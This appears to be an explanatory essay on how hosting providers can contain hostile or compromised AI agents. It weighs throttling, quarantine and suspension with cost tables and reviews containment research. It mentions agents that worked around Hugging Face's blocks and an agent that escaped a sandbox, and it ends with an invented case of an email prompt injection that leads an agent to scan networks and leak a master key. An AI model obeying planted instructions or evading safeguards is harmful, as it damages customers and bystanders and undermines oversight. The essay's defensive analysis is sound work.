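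Both c and b include recovery time. An estimate based only on how long Google suspended Railway's account would have missed nearly all the damage.

How much harm an attack does before someone looks at it depends on staffing. At $1,000 an hour, an overnight attack does $12,000 of harm if nobody looks for twelve hours, but at most $1,000 if someone looks within the hour.

### Three levels of suspicion

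The table uses invented figures, with H at $12,000 and no cost to bystanders. The last three columns give the net benefit at different levels of suspicion.

| Step | e | c | p = 0.05, m = 0.02 | p = 0.3, m = 0.1 | p = 0.95, m = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throttling | 0.5 | $100 | $202 | $1,710 | $5,690 |
| Quarantine | 0.9 | $1,500 | −$930 | $1,890 | $10,110 |
| Suspension | 0.95 | $20,000 | −$19,030 | −$14,580 | $8,830 |

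For quarantine at p = 0.3, for example, the sum is 0.3 × 0.9 × 12,000 − 0.9 × 1,500 = 3,240 − 1,350 = 1,890.

Throttling is the best choice when the evidence is weak, because it harms an innocent owner so little. Quarantine is slightly better than throttling at p = 0.3 and much better at p = 0.95. Suspension is still worse than quarantine at p = 0.95, because it stops only slightly more harm and does 13 times as much damage to an honest owner. It becomes the best step only when the provider is about 97% sure that the account holder is the attacker.

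That changes if the attacker holds the account's master credentials and can replace each quarantined machine. If quarantine then stops only 30% of the harm, its net benefit at p = 0.95 falls to $3,270, compared with $8,830 for suspension. But this assumes that the attacker probably opened the account. If a thief took the credentials from an honest owner, m is close to zero and suspension does $9,170 more harm than good. Ending all sessions and freezing the management interface would probably work better.

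The result also depends on how much milder quarantine is than suspension. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), which tested automated defenders on a practice network, set the cost of restricting a machine's network access at half that of shutting the machine down. If the same ratio applied here, quarantine would cost $10,000. It would then do more harm than good at p = 0.3, and throttling would be the better step.

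Sometimes it is best to wait. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025) calculated the best policy for a defender who can wait, defend or reset a system under attack. In one version of the model, resetting was best when it carried a low penalty, defending was best when only defending did, and waiting was best when both carried high penalties.

### When bystanders pay

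Suppose the attacker with master credentials has an account that also hosts 100 small businesses, and suspending it would cost each of them $300. Then b is $30,000, and the net benefit of suspension drops from $8,830 to −$21,170. Throttling becomes the better step once bystanders lose more than $3,140 in total.

A crude tool can have the same effect on quarantine. Suppose the host can isolate an agent only by blocking an address that forty shops share. If each shop loses $200, b is $8,000. At p = 0.95, quarantine still does more good than harm, but its net benefit is smaller than that of throttling. At p = 0.3, it does $6,110 more harm than good. A host that can isolate the single workload avoids that $8,000 loss.

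*Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) measured the savings from narrower containment. Its controller records what each agent in a team reads from the others. When an alert flags a faulty output, the controller traces which agents have used it and acts only on those. The researchers also ran the same faulty workflows with the built-in controls of A2A, Google's system for connecting agents.

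| Response to the alert | Runs with no harmful action afterwards | Healthy work kept (median) |
|---|---|---|
| A2A: cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A: cancel every agent | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| Airlock: quarantine all affected agents | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock: block only the risky actions | 42 of 42 | 100% |

Cancelling the faulty agent often failed because other agents had already read its output. Airlock's two methods, quarantine and a narrower one, did not differ reliably in these runs. In a harder test, where affected agents kept starting new tasks, quarantine preserved 54% of the healthy work and the narrower method preserved all of it. In a trial with real lamps, the narrower method blocked the wrong lamp commands while an affected assistant kept answering users and got five of six answers right.

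The narrower method acts broadly at first and can place extra temporary holds. Once every machine has confirmed its restrictions and the controller has caught up with the machines' records, the method releases the holds it doesn't need. This took a median of 0.18 seconds. The controller also counts a measure as useful only if the command can arrive before the harm. When the researchers delayed commands by four seconds, a version that ignored the delay let a harmful action through in one of 12 runs.

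These results probably overstate what a hosting provider could achieve. In the main comparisons, every alert was correct, equivalent to setting p to 1, and the agents weren't trying to evade the controller. The controller also had access to all the messages between agents, while a host usually sees only traffic. When Zhan and colleagues overloaded the controller with a 63-agent workflow, its records fell as much as 91 seconds behind, and 21 of 22 runs had at least one harmful action after the alert.

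### Where the formula fails

Providers rarely know p. Most alarms are false when hostile workloads are rare, and a new kind of attack has no past cases to count. But the choice isn't very sensitive to p. With the figures above, and m at a third of p, throttling is the best step from about p = 0.02 to p = 0.27, so a provider that can't tell 10% from 20% would still make the same choice. It does need to know whether p is closer to 10% or 60%, and it can learn that by recording how past alarms turned out.

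The formula is also unreliable when the harm could be catastrophic. If a hostile workload has a one-in-500 chance of causing $50 million of damage, that adds $100,000 to H, and quarantine becomes the best step even at p = 0.05. But nobody can reliably distinguish a one-in-500 chance from a one-in-5,000 chance, and at one in 5,000, throttling is best again. The provider would do better to decide beforehand which workloads it will isolate on weak evidence, such as those that can control medical equipment. It also has to consider that stopping a hospital's server could itself kill patients.

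Finally, the provider doesn't bear most of these costs. Suppose its contract limits what an owner can recover to $600, and it counts only that amount as c. At p = 0.3, suspension then seems to bring a net benefit of $2,880 and quarantine $2,700, so the provider suspends the account. But suspension does $14,580 more harm than good once you count the owner's full losses. A provider that also ignored harm to strangers would do nothing. The formula can't correct this, but refunds, liability or pressure from other networks might.

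### Proposed ladders of response

Several researchers have proposed fixed sequences of steps, which staff could follow more easily than a calculation during an attack. AEGIS, the monitor for research clusters, moves from throttling to ending the job. Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, designed a ladder with four levels:

1. Watch the agent more closely and require a person's approval for high-risk decisions.
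2. Let it finish its current task but not plan new ones.
3. Withdraw some tools, or replace them with read-only versions.
4. Move it to an isolated environment where its tools return realistic but fake results.

All four researchers worked at the bank Barclays, one as an intern. Their example is a trading agent that someone stops halfway through a trade, leaving the bank exposed to losses. The second level would reduce that risk and also help with half-finished bookings, but a host can apply it only if it controls the agent's loop. On an ordinary virtual server, the host could apply a rough version of the third level by blocking some destinations.

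The evidence for MI9 is weak. One language model wrote the 1,033 test scenarios, another produced the logs of MI9's response, and a model scored the results. MI9 detected 99.8% of violations but blocked only 57.8% of attempts. About 65% of the scenarios contained an attack, so its low false alarm rate shows little about a host where perhaps one workload in 10,000 is hostile. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that MI9 still needs testing on live systems.

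*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes different responses for accidents and for AI systems that deliberately resist control. For accidents, it recommends automatic circuit breakers that people can reset quickly, like those that halt stock trading when prices plunge. For an AI that resists, it recommends authorised steps of increasing severity, each kept in place until someone verifies that the threat is gone.

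Gruetzemacher's framework has three classes of containment. Class 0 disrupts at most a single data centre, Class 1 includes shutting down cloud regions, and Class 2 includes shutting down power supplies. Nearly everything a host would do about one agent belongs in Class 0. He suggests using a class only when the expected damage is roughly as large as the damage the containment would do. The formula above sets a stricter test when the evidence is uncertain. At p = 0.3, the harm from the agent must be almost four times the harm from quarantine before quarantine does net good.

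The paper is a proposal and tests none of these measures. Two parts of it fit hosting badly. It distinguishes accidents from adversaries, but a host often can't tell which it faces. The July agents, for example, were only trying to pass a test, but they worked around Hugging Face's blocks. The paper also calls for systems to disconnect by default if the circuit breaker is compromised. That may suit a dangerous AI laboratory, but at a hosting provider it would let one failure in the safety system take every customer offline.

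### The case for automatic action

An automatic system can act before a person has read the alarm. AWS restricted Hercz's exposed key 13 seconds before a stranger first used it. Based on the timeline Schneier quotes, the July agents averaged about 160 recorded actions an hour over four and a half days. At that rate, a provider that gave its customer 24 hours to respond would have allowed nearly 4,000 more actions.

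*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) treats speed as a separate vulnerability because it makes the other weaknesses worse. IMDA, Singapore's communications regulator, also supports automatic first steps. Its *OpenAI Agent Escaped Sandbox to Compromise Hugging Face AI Repository* (2026) advises organisations that use AI platforms to set their most serious alerts to block the activity as well as notify staff.

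People also make the wrong decision when they have time, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June.

### The case against

An employee who misjudges a case usually harms one customer, but a faulty rule like Railway's anti-fraud rule can harm thousands at once. Errors on that scale also take longer to repair. If staff can review six cases an hour, 300 mistaken quarantines take 50 hours to review, so the last customers reviewed lose far more than the formula's estimate for a single case.

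Attackers can exploit automatic defences too. daily.dev describes a paper from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which a researcher imitated a serious attack to trick Microsoft's automatic system into disabling every account in a company directory, including the administrators'. These defences can also confuse defenders. longform.social reports an incident in which security leaders treated the spread of automatic containment as an emergency until they discovered its cause.

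A person in charge can still make an error that affects many customers. Cloudflare (2025) describes how an employee handling a report about one phishing site mistakenly disabled the gateway to R2, the company's storage service. Every R2 customer lost access for 59 minutes. Staff found the cause after half an hour, but the tool they tried to use to reverse the action depended on R2 and was also down, so they had to wait for a team with deeper access to the systems.

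### Combining automatic steps with human review

A provider can combine the two by acting automatically and checking soon afterwards. The next table compares the net benefit of three approaches at p = 0.3 and m = 0.1, assuming that the attack does $12,000 of harm, spread evenly over its length, and that a ten-minute check always gives the right answer. An innocent owner who is back online after ten minutes loses $200.

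| Approach | 12-hour attack | 1-hour attack | 20-minute attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine, review the next day | $1,890 | $1,890 | $1,890 |
| Check for ten minutes, then quarantine if hostile | $2,895 | $2,400 | $1,320 |
| Quarantine, check within ten minutes, release if innocent | $2,800 | $2,800 | $2,800 |

Checking first works slightly better than quarantining first against a slow attack, but much worse against a fast one. The provider seldom knows which kind it faces, so quarantining first is safer, as long as a person or an automated system checks within ten minutes. Real checks are sometimes wrong, which would lower the figures in the last two rows.

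This approach depends on being able to undo the step. Microsoft's attack disruption system lets a company's security team reverse every automatic action it takes. The Cloudflare outage shows that the tool for undoing a step must also work while the affected service is down, and staff should practise using it.

Some providers might prefer a time limit, so that a forgotten quarantine ends by itself. This protects innocent owners but also frees attackers. If an attack would last twelve hours and an unreviewed quarantine lapses after two, the quarantine stops only about 15% of the harm instead of 90%. A throttle left on throughout the attack would stop more. It is better to turn an expiring quarantine into a throttle than to lift it entirely, and to alert a second employee before it expires. Microsoft instead describes staff releasing contained devices and users after investigating.

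A cap on automatic actions per hour limits the damage from a faulty rule. A rule as faulty as Railway's, which stopped about 3% of workloads, could stop 30,000 at a provider with a million. With a cap of 20 an hour, it would stop at most 20 in the 14 minutes that Railway's engineers took to notice. But under the same cap, the provider would need 25 hours to quarantine 500 hostile workloads. It can throttle any flagged workloads beyond the cap and call someone in to decide whether to raise it.

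Protected lists block automatic action against accounts where a mistake would be especially damaging. Cloudflare's abuse system did not protect the company's own production accounts this way until after the outage. But an attacker who hijacks a protected account is protected too. Microsoft lets customers exclude users, devices and addresses from automatic containment but advises against it because exclusions weaken the defence. A host could protect hospitals, hosting platforms and its own systems from automatic suspension while still allowing a throttle or the quarantine of a single workload.

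Requiring a second person to approve a suspension costs little if a quarantine is already in place. In the first table, suspension stops only five percentage points more harm than quarantine, or $600 over twelve hours. Waiting an hour for a colleague costs at most about $50, compared with $20,000 for wrongly suspending an honest owner. The wait costs about $650 an hour even if the attacker can evade most of the quarantine. After its outage, Cloudflare decided to require a second person's approval when an investigator wants to disable a product beyond what the system recommends.

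Providers can also leave uncertain cases to people. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) presents a method for calculating when to respond automatically and when to alert an operator. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a design that always sends highly uncertain decisions to a person. Its software also tests each containment step on a simplified copy of the network first, to see whether other services would fail. This test could reveal that a repair tool depends on the service it is meant to repair, but only if the copy includes that dependency.

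### An invented incident on a shared host

A small host runs 60 customers' virtual servers on one physical machine, and all of them send traffic through one shared address. A travel agency has rented three of these servers for the past four years. One runs its website, one runs its booking database, and one runs an AI agent that answers suppliers' emails. The host's costs and probabilities come from the first table unless stated otherwise.

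At 03:00 on a Sunday, the agent reads an email containing planted instructions. At 03:04, it starts scanning 30 new addresses a second for open databases.

The port-sweep alarm goes off at 03:05, when the agent has tried about 1,800 addresses. Most such alarms are false, so the software sets p to 0.05 and limits the agent to one new connection a second on all ports except the web ports. Over the next five minutes, the agent tries 300 more addresses instead of 9,000. If this had been an authorised test, its owner would have noticed only a slow scan.

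At 03:09 a library's monitoring system reports repeated attempts to log in to its database. The report includes the exact time and the port the connections came from, so the software can identify which of the 60 customers is responsible. The host's traffic records match the report. In the host's past cases, about 60% of workloads with both a port sweep and a confirmed complaint were hostile. The customer has an old account and has always paid, so the software sets m at 0.05. Quarantine now has a net benefit of $5,055, compared with $3,505 for throttling and −$12,160 for suspension.

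At 03:10, the software checks that the account is not on the protected list and that there have been only three automatic quarantines in the past hour, below the limit of 20. It then cuts the agent's server off from everything except a repair channel, closes its open connections, pauses the server and copies its disk and memory. It also revokes the credential the host issued to the agent. The website and the booking database stay online. Blocking the shared address would have stopped the attack just as quickly but cut off 59 other customers.

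By 03:11 the system has phoned the agency's owner, who doesn't answer, and alerted the on-call employee. If nobody reviews the quarantine by 05:10, the system will replace it with a throttle and call a second employee.

At 03:19 someone outside the host uses the agency's master key to start two new servers. The agency had pasted that key into a file the agent could read, and the agent had sent it out before the quarantine. The employee on call opens the case at 03:24 and sees the new servers in the management records. By 03:27 she has revoked the key, ended all sessions, frozen the management interface and quarantined both servers.

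She considers suspending the account and calls a colleague, because the host requires two people for a suspension. They are now 98% sure that an attack is under way, but the attacker is almost certainly a thief, not the agency, so they put m at 0.02. They estimate that the measures already in place stop 85% of the harm and cost the agency $2,000. Those measures therefore have a net benefit of $8,036, compared with −$8,428 for suspension. At 03:35 they decide not to suspend the account.

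The owner calls back at 03:50, and the employee confirms his identity with the recovery code he registered when he opened the account. He says the agent was partway through rebooking 80 travellers. She gives him the time of the cutoff and a list of the agent's last connections, so he can check which bookings went through before he restarts anything.

At 06:00 the host unfreezes the management interface. The agency rebuilds the agent from clean software with new keys and leaves out its old notes until someone has read them. The host replies to the library, copies the disks of the two servers the thief started, and then deletes those servers. It also records the case as a true alarm, which slightly raises its estimate of p for the next port sweep that comes with a complaint.
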